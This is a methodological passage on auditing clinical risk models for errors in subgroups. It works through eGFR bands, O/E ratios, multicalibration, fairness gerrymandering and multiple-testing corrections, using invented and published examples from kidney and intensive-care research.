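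Checking more characteristics one at a time gives limited information about their combinations. Two sexes, four eGFR bands and three age groups form 24 combinations, but checking each characteristic separately gives only nine totals. Only seven of these are independent, because the totals for each characteristic add up to the same number of patients with the outcome. This means 17 of the 24 counts can still vary while all nine totals stay the same.

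Exact cancellation like that in the second table would be a rare coincidence, but the pattern in the first table is much more realistic. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression that includes sex makes the expected number of outcomes equal the observed number in each sex in the training data, however badly the model handles eGFR. A good O/E ratio in women and in men is therefore nearly automatic in patients similar to those in the training data, and is weak evidence about other aspects of the model's performance.

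A check by eGFR is still needed when the model includes eGFR, because the model may use it badly. Van Calster and colleagues suggest calibration plots for subgroups whether or not the model includes the variable that defines them.

### Small gaps by sex, larger ones elsewhere

Results like those in the first table occur in practice. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, tested a model that predicts death in hospital within 30 days of admission to intensive care. These are some of their results for 9,806 patients held out of training. The O/E ratios are calculated from the published death rates and average predictions.

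| Group | Patients | Died | AUC | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,555 | 10.2% | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Women | 4,251 | 11.1% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Aged 18–49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Aged 80 or over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Black | 895 | 7.7% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Other or unknown race | 1,826 | 16.7% | 0.91 | 1.22 |

The model performed almost identically in women and men, but its AUC was 0.10 lower in the oldest patients (confidence interval 0.83 to 0.87) than in the youngest (0.94 to 0.97). The average prediction for the oldest patients was about right, but the model was worse at predicting which of them would die, possibly because very old patients in intensive care have more similar risks. Recalibration would not improve the model's ability to distinguish between them.

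The larger errors in predicted risk were in two groups with above-average AUCs. The model predicted that about 10.1% of Black patients would die, and 7.7% did. For patients of other or unknown race, it predicted 13.7%, and 16.7% died.

Established scores have similar weaknesses. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested CHARGE-AF, a score for the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), on the records of 4.75 million Americans. The concordance index, a version of the AUC for follow-up data, fell from 0.72 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.57 at ages 85 to 90. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because age is a strong predictor and varies little within the oldest group. The calibration slope also fell, from 1.22 to 0.42, so the score greatly exaggerated the differences in risk among the oldest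 people. CHARGE-AF also performed poorly in people who already had heart failure. A score for heart attack and stroke similarly discriminated less well at older ages.

CHARGE-AF, however, performed differently in women and men. Its discrimination was somewhat better in women, but at ages 65 to 74 its sensitivity was 31 percentage points lower in women and its specificity was 33 points higher. Sex is not an input to the score, but height and weight are. The sensitivity gap was widest between ages 65 and 84, so a single sensitivity figure for each sex would have described few people well.

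A model can also perform worse for people who belong to two groups than for either group as a whole. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined another model that predicts death in intensive care. Its performance differed significantly between White and Black patients but not between women and men. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57 in women, 0.45 in Black patients and 0.36 in Black women. This measure tends to be higher in groups with higher death rates. Only 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients, so it probably exaggerates how much worse the model performs for them. The AUC was 0.86 in Black patients and 0.89 in White patients.

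### Fairness gerrymandering

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call the pattern in the second table "fairness gerrymandering", comparing it to drawing electoral districts to suit one party. Their example is a program that selects only Black men and White women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it selects half of all men, half of all women, half of Black people and half of White people, even though it selects everyone in two of the combinations and no one in the other two.

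Each group's score is its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. Each combination in the example scores 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.125. Weighting by size keeps tiny groups, whose rates are mostly noise, from dominating the audit, but it can also hide real harm. With a tolerance of 0.02, a program would pass if it selected no one from a group making up 4% of the population and half of everyone else.

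The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so checking them one by one quickly becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated group is equivalent to predicting a model's decisions from the protected characteristics alone. If a rule based on age, sex and ethnicity predicts whom the model flags much better than guessing does, then either the patients it picks out or the remaining patients must have an unusual flag rate. An auditor can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict the flags from these characteristics, then use the classifier's rule to identify the group. To look for groups with poor sensitivity, the auditor does the same using only patients who had the outcome.

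The equivalence also means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can be sure of finding the worst group in every dataset, so a search that finds nothing has not cleared the model. Ordinary methods often work anyway. On a dataset about crime in American communities, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search groups defined by weighted sums of 18 protected characteristics. A learning program then adjusted its classifier to reduce the gap for the worst group found, and the search was repeated. The final classifier had roughly equal false positive rates across all those groups and was still usefully accurate. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for equalising single groups frequently left substantial gaps in combined ones in later experiments.

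The risk of a false alarm depends on how complex the rules that define the groups can be. If the rules are simple and the sample is large, the gaps in the data are close to those in the population, but a search with unrestricted rules can find gaps that are due to chance. Because the method compares flags or error rates, even a real gap may come from a true difference in risk between groups.

### Calibration in every group at once

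Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a counterpart for predicted risks called multicalibration. The auditor specifies a large collection of groups, such as every group that four characteristics can define. A model is multicalibrated if, in each group and at each level of predicted risk, the average true risk is within a set tolerance of the prediction.

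Their algorithm starts with any model and looks for a group and a prediction level where the average is off by more than the tolerance. It shifts those predictions to the right level and repeats the search until it finds no more violations. For the second invented model, it might first raise low-eGFR men from 20% to 30%, then correct the other three cells in turn. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this kind of correction can make any model multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

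These are mathematical results, not findings about a clinical model, but they show what such an audit requires. The number of patients needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 doubles it. Auditing smaller groups requires many more patients. In the simplest version of the calculation, which the paper later improves, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the number needed by 64.

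Each round chooses its next group after looking at the data, so if every round reuses the same patients, the algorithm can raise false alarms and begin correcting noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one person's record can influence the result.

### Testing whether any group is miscalibrated

An auditor with a few thousand patients may do better to start with a yes-or-no question. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, test whether there is any group, however defined, whose predicted risks are wrong by more than a tolerance. In outline, the auditor does the following:

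1. Split the patients into two parts. In the first, train several models to predict the residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk.
2. Sort the patients in the second part by their predicted residuals, largest first.
3. Work down the list, adding up the actual residuals, with more weight on patients whose predicted residuals are larger. Note the highest total.
4. Simulate outcomes many times on the assumption that the audited model is right, and see how often chance produces a total that high.

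If the prediction model is badly calibrated for some group and the residual models can identify that group, its members will be near the top of the list, and the total will rise before it levels off.

Suppose an auditor applies this to the second invented model and splits each cell evenly between the two parts. The second part has 100 patients from the two cells with more outcomes than predicted. If a residual model has learned the pattern, it ranks these patients first, and about 30 of them have the outcome rather than the predicted 20. Chance alone would produce 30 or more about 1% of the time.

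The false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen 5% regardless of the sample size or the quality of the residual models, because those models are trained without data from the patients in the second part. Bad residual models only make the test less likely to detect an error. Feng and colleagues also offer a version that uses every patient for both training and testing, but its limit on false alarms holds only approximately, in large samples. When they audited a model that predicts death, their method had more than twice the power of existing tests.

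A significant result does not identify the group, although the position of the peak suggests how large the group is. A nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was weak. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) used a different test, which checks whether predictions fall outside a confidence band. That test detected two overfitted models only when 60% of the data had been used for training.

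### Finding out which patients

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, use a decision tree to describe the groups. For each characteristic, the program sorts patients by its value and compares the cumulative share of observed outcomes with the cumulative share of predicted outcomes. If calibration doesn't vary with that characteristic, the two shares rise together. The program finds the largest gap between them and shuffles the data 500 times to see how often chance produces a gap as large. It splits the patients on the characteristic with the smallest p-value, if that value is still significant after correction for the number of characteristics, and then repeats the process within each resulting group.

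In the first invented model, low-eGFR patients have 75% of the observed outcomes and 50% of the predicted ones. The gap is 25 percentage points for eGFR and zero for sex, so the tree would correctly split on eGFR. In the second model, both gaps are zero, so the tree would stop before its first split and pass a model that is wrong in every cell. Neher and Wolfson's simulations don't test this case, because the characteristics involved always had individual effects as well as a combined one. The method also compares shares rather than totals, so it cannot detect a model that underestimates everybody's risk by the same proportion and needs to be used alongside an overall O/E ratio.

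In simulations with 1,000 patients and a correctly calibrated model, the tree made at least one split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It made a split in 94% of simulations with a large error. Neher and Wolfson control false alarms separately at each split, so the 4.8% figure doesn't mean that 95% of the groups in a finished tree are real. They treat the estimated errors in the final groups as exploratory.

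They then tried it on 30,510 patients from a trial of treatments for heart attack. Six models of 30-day mortality had similar AUCs (0.78 to 0.82) and generally good overall calibration. The trees still found groups with substantial errors, most of them defined by combinations of three or more characteristics. One detailed model underestimated risk in 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no previous cardiovascular disease. Age, sex, blood pressure and heart failure severity recurred across the models.

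Images and free text are harder to split into groups, because nobody has listed their characteristics. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 88% in men and 87% in women. The researchers used a separate, general-purpose image program to summarise each X-ray as a list of numbers, and added the model's prediction to the list. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups. Accuracy in these groups ranged from 61% to 92%, and sensitivity from 10% to 98%.

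In the worst group, the model's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%, so it flagged almost every image. This is less alarming than it looks, because the algorithm had used the model's predictions to form the groups, and this one consisted largely of images with high predictions. Any model would have high sensitivity and low specificity in such a group. About 61% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so the predictions could have been perfectly calibrated if they averaged 61%. The low AUC (0.67) does not prove error either, because selecting images with similar predictions tends to lower the AUC.

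Other groups deserve more attention. In one group with a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index, the model found only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Another group had many patients with pacemakers. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

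To guard against false alarms, they formed the groups on one set of images, measured performance on another, and corrected for the number of comparisons. After correction, sensitivity still differed significantly in 7 of the 15 groups. These precautions make it unlikely that the gaps are due to sampling chance, but they cannot remove a gap caused by how the groups were defined.

### Does enough slicing always find a bad group?

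A developer who receives one of these results may reply, with good reason, that some group will always have the worst result. If we divide a faultless model's patients into 24 groups of 100, each with 20 expected outcomes, the worst group will typically have an O/E ratio of about 1.4 by chance alone, not far from the 1.5 in the invented tables. Kearns and colleagues also point out that one could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified.

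A simple way to solve the second problem is to allow only groups that someone could have identified when the model made its prediction. This rule includes patients with an initial eGFR below 70 but excludes patients who developed CKD unexpectedly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a similar principle to distinguish a group that a model overlooked from one that was merely lucky.

For the first problem, the auditor checks whether the error recurs in patients who weren't used to find it, since an error that arose by chance rarely will. Neher and Wolfson held out a fifth of their heart attack patients for this check, and the errors in the tree's groups were strongly correlated between the two sets. Excluding groups of fewer than 50 patients made the results more stable.

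A ranking of groups from one part of the data may not hold in another. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* examined 158 groups of intensive-care patients, all named in advance, for disagreement between two models, which is not the same as miscalibration. Rankings from two parts of the data had a correlation of 0.03, although they used somewhat different measures. Nine groups had a statistically distinguishable gap between the models, but none met the full criteria for high priority. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no real difference, the paper's test raised a false alarm 61% of the time.

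An audit that tests several groups also needs a correction for multiple testing. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Ismukhamedova and colleagues reported 18 subgroups without a correction, so the limit would be 0.05/18, or 0.0028. Their published figures imply p-values for the O/E ratio of roughly 0.0001 in patients of other or unknown race and 0.02 in Black patients. Only the first is below the limit. But the interval for Black patients runs from about 0.61 to 0.95, so that result is inconclusive. It is not a reason to drop the question, and the next audit should name that group in advance.

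The Holm correction gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* (Keryakos, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) used it on groups chosen in advance by age, sepsis and kidney injury, and reported AUCs above 0.80 in all of them. The test set had only about 300 patients, so the study could easily have missed a serious difference.

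Strict corrections for multiple testing suit the few groups on which an audit's verdict depends. For a list of leads to follow up, an auditor can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the findings. Checking a false lead takes an analyst some time, but an error that nobody follows up continues to affect patients.

Correcting for multiple tests can hide real errors, even ones as large as those in the second table. Tested separately, the cells with 30 outcomes each have a p-value of about 0.02, and those with 10 each have a p-value of about 0.01. The Bonferroni limit for four tests is 0.0125, so the two cells with 30 outcomes, where the model underestimates risk, would not count as significant. A single test of all four cells together gives a p-value of about 0.00005. It is often better to test first whether the model is miscalibrated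 in any cell, and only then to test which cells are affected.

None of the search methods would help much with the Emirati kidney data, because splitting the 56 cases in two leaves 28 for the search and 28 for confirmation. It is more practical to name the eGFR bands in advance and test only those. Even then, confirming the suspected error just above an eGFR of 60 will require data from new patients, because the suspicion came from this cohort and Nguycharoen probably trained the model on most of it.

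## Checking predictions within eGFR bands

An auditor can check for prediction errors at different eGFR levels by dividing patients into eGFR bands and comparing observed with expected outcomes in each band. The arithmetic is the same as for women and men, but the auditor also has to choose the band boundaries. A poor choice can hide an error or make a chance difference look like one.

### Where to put the cut points

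Clinical stages are less suitable as bands for a model of new CKD, although doctors already know them and other audits use them. Everyone starts with an eGFR of at least 60, so only categories G1 and G2 remain, and G2 is very broad. If the hazard falls by 8% per unit of eGFR, as in the Emirati clinics, it is about 11 times as high at 60 as at 89. Splitting G2 at 75 helps, but the two men Nguycharoen's model missed, with eGFRs of 60.1 and 61.8, would still share a band with people at 74. With enough cases, an auditor could use a separate band for 60 to 64.

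A cut point can also mark the level at which treatment changes. Doctors have often used an eGFR below 20 or 15 to decide when to prepare for dialysis. Some now use the Kidney Failure Risk Equation (KFRE) instead. Its usual form predicts kidney failure from age, sex, eGFR and urine albumin. I.M. Matters' *Equation for kidney failure risk that excludes race shows better sensitivity, specificity* describes a comparison of the two methods in 3,873 people with CKD. A KFRE risk above 20% identified 68% to 78% of those who needed dialysis or a transplant within two years, depending on how the researchers calculated eGFR. An eGFR below 20 identified 42% to 66%, with almost the same specificity.

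The choice is less clear-cut in the French cohort of *Enhancing vascular access planning in CKD*, where a KFRE risk of at least 40% had a lower two-year sensitivity than an eGFR below 15 (64.5% vs. 77.2%) but a higher specificity (88.7% vs. 63.0%). When a hospital replaces an eGFR rule with a model, care may change for patients on either side of the old limit, so that limit is a useful cut point between eGFR bands.

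Quantiles put equal numbers of patients in each band, but the bands may make little clinical sense. *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* (Cleary, Prieto Merino and colleagues, 2026) studied 116,158 adults in Stockholm with CKD stages 3 and 4. The quartile cut-offs for eGFR were 44, 51 and 56. Quartiles would therefore create three narrow bands between 44 and 60 and combine stage 4 with almost all of stage 3b in the remaining band.

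Quantiles of predicted risk can cause the same problem. Cleary and colleagues checked calibration in five equal-sized groups, and the highest group started at a predicted risk of 0.45%. British guidance recommends referral at 5%, so this group combined everyone near that threshold with people whose predicted risk was less than a tenth as high.

The auditor can instead set the limits so that each band has the same number of expected outcomes. This makes the O/E ratios about equally precise, and the auditor can do it before seeing any outcomes. But the limits will then differ between hospitals, which makes results harder to compare. Clinical limits are better for most audits, with a rule for merging any band that turns out to be too small.

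The protocol should state each band's limits exactly, such as "at least 60 and below 75", and specify whether the auditor rounds eGFR before assigning patients to bands. It should also name the eGFR equation. In *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation*, switching between the CKD-EPI equation and a European one, EKFC, did not meaningfully change the KFRE's AUC, which stayed between 0.95 and 0.97. But when eGFR came from cystatin C, the calibration intercept for two-year risk was 0.00 with EKFC and −0.40 with CKD-EPI, which indicates that the KFRE overestimated risk with CKD-EPI.

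Cleary and colleagues also warn that eGFR readings taken soon after acute kidney injury can put a patient in too low a band. Several such patients could make the model seem to overestimate risk in that band.

### Three bands, 1,000 patients

An invented audit of a model for new CKD gives these results:

| Initial eGFR | Patients | Expected outcomes | Observed outcomes | O/E ratio (95% interval) |
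|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–74 | 200 | 50 | 60 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.48) |
| 75–89 | 300 | 30 | 26 | 0.87 (0.60 to 1.25) |
| 90 or more | 500 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 (0.15 to 1.06) |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) |

Overall, the model passes the protocol's limits of 0.80 and 1.25, but the result for each of the three bands is inconclusive. Each band's interval includes 1, so a separate test of that band would not be significant, but the interval also extends past at least one limit.

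Roy and colleagues list three explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: there is none, the auditor looked at the wrong characteristic, or the group was too small. Small numbers are a serious concern here. The ratios also fall steadily as eGFR rises. Unlike separate tests of each band, a test for trend can take this pattern into account.

The largest proportional error is in the highest eGFR band, but it matters least for referral because the average predicted risk (2%) and the observed risk (0.8%) are both far below a referral threshold of 10%. In the lowest band, the model predicts a risk of 25%, but 30% of patients develop CKD, so some patients whose predicted risk is just below the threshold may miss a referral they need.

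### When a band has few cases

The standard formula for the interval is unreliable with only four cases. An exact calculation for the top band gives 0.11 to 1.02, which barely includes 1. If the band had no cases, the standard formula would fail because it divides by the number of cases, but an exact interval would be 0 to 0.37.

Merging bands gives each band more cases, but the result depends on which bands the auditor merges. Combining the top two gives an O/E ratio of 30/40, or 0.75. Combining the bottom two gives 86/80, or 1.08, and removes most of the apparent error. The protocol should therefore include a rule for merging, such as joining any band with fewer than 20 expected outcomes to the band below it. The rule should use expected outcomes because a band with few observed cases may be one where the model overestimates risk.

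Collecting more data is better when possible. To have an 80% chance of passing a perfectly calibrated model within the same limits, an audit would need about 630 patients in the lowest band, 1,900 in the middle band and 10,300 in the top band. The top band needs so many because only 2% of its patients are expected to develop CKD.

Few hospitals would want to follow 10,300 healthy people to settle a question that hardly affects referrals. For a low-risk band, the protocol could instead limit the absolute error to, say, two percentage points. The top band would pass, because its average prediction was 2% and the exact interval for its observed risk runs from 0.2% to 2.0%. The protocol has to set this limit in advance too.

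### Which patients the model misses

Sensitivity within each band shows who goes without a referral. These are invented results for the same patients at a threshold of 10%:

| Initial eGFR | Patients flagged | Cases flagged | Cases missed | Sensitivity | Sensitivity implied by the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–74 | 160 of 200 | 55 | 5 | 92% | 94% |
| 75–89 | 120 of 300 | 18 | 8 | 69% | 67% |
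| 90 or more | 15 of 500 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 20% |

The last column shows the sensitivity the model would have if its predictions were right. The auditor calculates it by dividing the sum of the flagged patients' predicted risks by the sum for everyone in the band. In the lowest band, the flagged patients account for 47 of the 50 expected cases, or 94%.

The fall in sensitivity from 92% to 25% is less alarming than it looks, because the predictions imply a similar fall. In the top band, three of the 485 people the model did not flag developed the disease. Finding those three would mean referring many people who would stay well.

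Half of the 16 missed cases are in the middle eGFR band, where 8 of 180 unflagged patients (4.4%) developed CKD. That rate is still below the hospital's referral threshold, so these misses are a consequence of the threshold. If they are unacceptable, the hospital should reconsider it.

In the lowest band, 5 of the 40 unflagged patients (12.5%) developed CKD. This rate is above the 10% threshold, even though the band has the highest sensitivity. If these patients' average risk was above 10%, at least some of them should have been referred, so the misses suggest an error in the predictions. The exact confidence interval is 4% to 27%, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the band's O/E ratio of 1.20.

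### Why AUC falls inside a band

Patients in the same eGFR band differ little in eGFR, one of a kidney model's strongest predictors, so the AUC within a band is often much lower than in the whole population, even when every prediction is correct.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose eGFR is the only predictor and follows a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ, both in patients who develop CKD and in those who do not. Let d be the difference between the two groups' averages. If we pick one patient at random from each group, the difference between their eGFRs has an average of d and a standard deviation of σ√2. The probability of ranking the pair correctly is therefore Φ(d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With these distributions, the log odds of CKD change by β = d/σ² for each unit of eGFR. Substituting βσ² for d gives:

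AUC = Φ(βσ/√2)

β is the log odds ratio per unit, ignoring its sign. A value of 0.08 is close to the 8% fall in hazard per unit in the Emirati clinics. The AUC then depends only on how much eGFR varies:

| Standard deviation of eGFR (σ) | AUC when β = 0.08 |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.85 |
| 14 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 4.3 | 0.60 |

These figures are illustrative. The first standard deviation is close to that of the whole Emirati cohort. The second comes from *Development and Validation of a Canadian Prediction Equation for Incident CKD*, whose external validation cohort of 7.7 million people had a mean eGFR of 94 and a standard deviation of 14. The Canadian equation's own five-year AUC was about 0.90, because it does not rely on eGFR alone. If patients are spread evenly across a band, the standard deviation is about 8 for a band 28 units wide and 4.3 for a band 15 units wide. The formula assumes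 a normal distribution, so it is only approximate inside a band, where both ends of the distribution are cut off.

An AUC of 0.67 in a band is therefore a sign of error only if a correct model would have done better. To check this, the auditor can treat the predicted risks as true, simulate outcomes for the patients in the band many times, and calculate the AUC each time. If the observed AUC is clearly below the simulated values, the model ranks these patients worse than it would if its predictions were correct.

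The same doubt applies to groups found by a search algorithm. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) tested PREVENT, a set of American equations for cardiovascular risk that include eGFR, on data from a US national health survey. An algorithm split people into two halves, one where it predicted that PREVENT would rank them well and one where it predicted that PREVENT would rank them badly. On held-out data, the AUC was 0.88 in the first half and 0.78 in the second. The equations may be worse for the second half, or people in that half may have more similar risks.

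### Ranking within a band and against everyone

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the groups. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives this definition for measures of a treatment's effect, along with a stricter one, which requires that a measure with the same value in every group also have that value overall.

The O/E ratio and sensitivity are both collapsible, meaning that the overall value is a weighted average of the values in each band. The weights are expected outcomes for the O/E ratio and cases for sensitivity. Weighted this way, the three sensitivities in the invented audit average 82%, which is the overall figure. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show that subgroup net benefit is collapsible too. An auditor can therefore work out how much each band contributes to the overall result on any of these measures.

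AUC is not collapsible, because it also depends on pairs of patients from different bands. The 90 patients with CKD and 910 without it form 81,900 pairs. Suppose the model ranks them as follows:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both patients in the same band | 17,508 | 67% |
| Patient with CKD in a lower eGFR band | 59,096 | 92% |
| Patient with CKD in a higher eGFR band | 5,296 | 25% |
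| All | 81,900 | 82% |

The AUC could be 0.67 in every band and still be 0.82 overall, because only 21% of the pairs come from within a band. The overall calibration slope can also differ from the slope in every band. If the model's errors are constant within each band, the slope could be 1 in all three, but the overall slope would be above 1 because the model underestimates risk at low eGFR and overestimates it at high eGFR.

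Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, proved that the overall concordance index is likewise a weighted average over every pairing of groups, including each group with itself. They argue that comparisons across groups matter most when patients compete for limited care. A model could rank patients correctly within each sex yet put too many men ahead of women with greater need.

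Five bands already give 25 pairings, each with its own value, and the number becomes unwieldy with many groups. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one figure per group instead. This group-level AUC covers every pair of patients in which at least one belongs to the group, so it measures how well the model ranks the group's members against everyone.

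A test of the group-level AUC used PREVENT's predictions of heart attack and stroke in 166,088 American patients. The ordinary AUC was nearly the same in Hispanic patients (0.781) and non-Hispanic patients (0.777), but the group-level AUC was 0.710 in Hispanic patients and 0.785 in non-Hispanic patients. For people with public insurance, the ordinary AUC was 0.676 and the group-level AUC was 0.825.

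When Wang and colleagues used the concordance index instead, the comparison by ethnicity reversed, with group-level values of 0.841 for Hispanic patients and 0.775 for the others. An auditor's conclusion about which group the model served worse would therefore depend on which version they used.

Group-level AUC can also differ between bands for harmless reasons. In the invented audit, it would be 0.84, 0.80 and 0.89 from the lowest band to the highest, although the model ranks patients equally well within each band. The top band has the highest group-level AUC because most of its pairs compare a healthy person with a high eGFR to a patient with a low eGFR who developed CKD, which are easy to rank correctly. Group-level AUC can describe who would get priority in a queue, but calibration is a better test of whether the predictions are wrong.

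### Published audits by CKD stage

*CKD stage-specific utility of two equations for predicting 1-year risk of ESKD* tested the KFRE and an equation from Kaiser Permanente Northwest, an American health system, separately in each CKD stage. The outcome was end-stage kidney disease, defined as starting long-term dialysis or receiving a transplant.

| CKD stage | KFRE: concordance | KFRE: predicted risk | Kaiser equation: concordance | Kaiser equation: predicted risk |
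|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | Modestly too high | 0.77 | Slightly too low |
| 4 | 0.86 | Modestly too high | 0.85 | Too high |
| 5 | 0.76 | Too low | 0.72 | Too low, by up to 15.8% |

The KFRE overestimated risk in stage 3 and underestimated it in stage 5, although its concordance was equally good in both stages. These errors would have partly cancelled out in an overall O/E ratio. The underestimation in stage 5 was greatest for patients with a predicted risk between 20% and 32%, some of whom may have needed to prepare for dialysis sooner than their predicted risk indicated.

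Band width cannot explain all the differences in concordance. Stage 4 covers 15 units of eGFR and stage 3 covers 30, yet both equations ranked patients better in stage 4. Other predictors, such as urine albumin in the KFRE, may vary more among stage 4 patients or matter more to their risk.

*Novel Urinary Biomarkers For Improved Prediction Of Progressive eGFR Loss* used narrower bands. The KFRE's two-year AUC was 0.82 (interval 0.71 to 0.91) for patients with an eGFR of 40 to 49 and 0.71 (0.62 to 0.79) for those at 50 to 59, so the intervals overlap. The outcome was rapid loss of kidney function, but the KFRE is meant to predict kidney failure, so a low AUC here does not show that it predicts kidney failure poorly.

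Cleary and colleagues developed their equation because many patients never have the urine albumin test that the KFRE needs. Only 23% of their Stockholm patients had a recent result. The new equation uses ten predictors, including eGFR, age, sex and diabetes, and had a concordance of 0.944 in 28,338 patients held back for validation. Only 114 of those patients started dialysis or had a transplant within five years, too few for precise estimates by CKD stage. Cleary and colleagues therefore checked subgroups in the whole cohort, which had 850 such patients.

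They describe accuracy within subgroups, including CKD stages, as reasonably good. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because data from three quarters of the patients were also used to fit the equation. Their tests found almost no overfitting, but the problem remains because the equation includes eGFR as a straight-line term, and fitting it removes any steady trend in the errors along eGFR from the training data. The check could still have found a curved pattern of error, but it was unlikely to find the kind of trend in the invented audit. Only the held-back patients, or patients from elsewhere, could fairly test for that trend.

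*An independent validation of the kidney failure risk equation* reports excellent performance both in its whole group of 38,905 Koreans, which included people with a normal eGFR, and in the 13,244 of them with CKD stages 3 to 5. Those 13,244 probably had most of the kidney failures, so the KFRE's predictions could have been badly wrong for the other 25,661 without much effect on the overall figures. Checking the predictions for those people requires a separate O/E ratio.

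*Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* calculates predictions for hypothetical 50-year-old patients with an eGFR of 75, 45 or 23. Comparing these predictions shows how strongly the equations respond to eGFR. Like a partial dependence plot, however, the comparison cannot reveal errors in the predictions because it doesn't use patient outcomes.

### Deaths can change a band's O/E ratio

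Many people with advanced kidney disease die before their kidneys fail, and auditors treat those deaths in different ways. For example, a band might have 100 patients and 16 expected kidney failures. Forty patients die early in follow-up, and 12 of the remaining 60 later develop kidney failure. An auditor who counts what happened finds a risk of 12% and an O/E ratio of 0.75, so the predictions look too high. An auditor who censors the deaths, treating them as if follow-up had merely ended, estimates a risk of 12/60, or 20%, and an O/E ratio of 1.25, so the same predictions look too low. Death rates usually differ between eGFR bands, so this choice can create an apparent error in one band but not in another.

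Two studies of the KFRE in the same Stockholm database show how much such choices may matter. Cleary and colleagues censored deaths and found an O/E ratio of 2.11 in patients with a urine albumin result. The error appeared to be confined to the fifth of patients with the highest predictions. Walker, Carrero and colleagues (2025), in *The kidney failure risk equation in people with CKD and multimorbidity*, counted deaths as a competing outcome and found a five-year O/E ratio of 1.05 among people with at least two other long-term conditions. In their Stockholm cohort, 23.7% of patients died within five years and 2.6% developed kidney failure.

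The treatment of deaths is probably not the only reason for the gap. Walker and colleagues also used a version of the KFRE calibrated for Britain, required a cystatin C measurement, and accepted patients on the basis of a single low eGFR. In UK Biobank, where deaths were much rarer, the same version had a ratio of 1.75 among people with several conditions. To compare bands across hospitals, an auditor therefore needs the same model version, inclusion rules and treatment of deaths at each hospital.

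## Checking predictions across the whole range of eGFR

The O/E ratios in the three invented eGFR bands fell steadily from 1.20 to 0.40, but the result for each band was inconclusive. An auditor can get a clearer answer from the same 1,000 patients by using the order of the bands or, better, each patient's exact eGFR.

### What bands lose

A band's O/E ratio is an average, so it may not describe any of the patients in the band. Suppose that in the lowest band, from 60 to 74, the 100 patients with an eGFR below 67 had 42 outcomes against 30 expected, and the other 100 had 18 against 20. The band's ratio would be 1.20, but the ratios for the two groups would be 1.40 and 0.90. The model would be underestimating risk only in the group closer to the diagnostic limit.

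The conclusion also depends on where the lowest band is cut off. With a cut at 67, the band's interval runs from 1.11 to 1.76, which excludes 1, but moving the cut to 75 changes the interval to 0.97 to 1.48, which includes 1. Statisticians at Vanderbilt University's medical centre (VUMC) warn that analysts can find cut points that make the same association positive or negative.

Some researchers try many cut points and keep the one with the smallest p-value. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say that nobody should ever do this, because it exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes the confidence interval too narrow. Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, tested such cut points in hip fracture models built from samples with 25 fractures each.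 Splitting every continuous predictor at its "optimal" point gave an average concordance index of 0.857 in the patients used to choose the points, but 0.763 in other patients. Splitting at the median gave 0.799 and 0.765, so searching for the optimal point did not improve discrimination in other patients.

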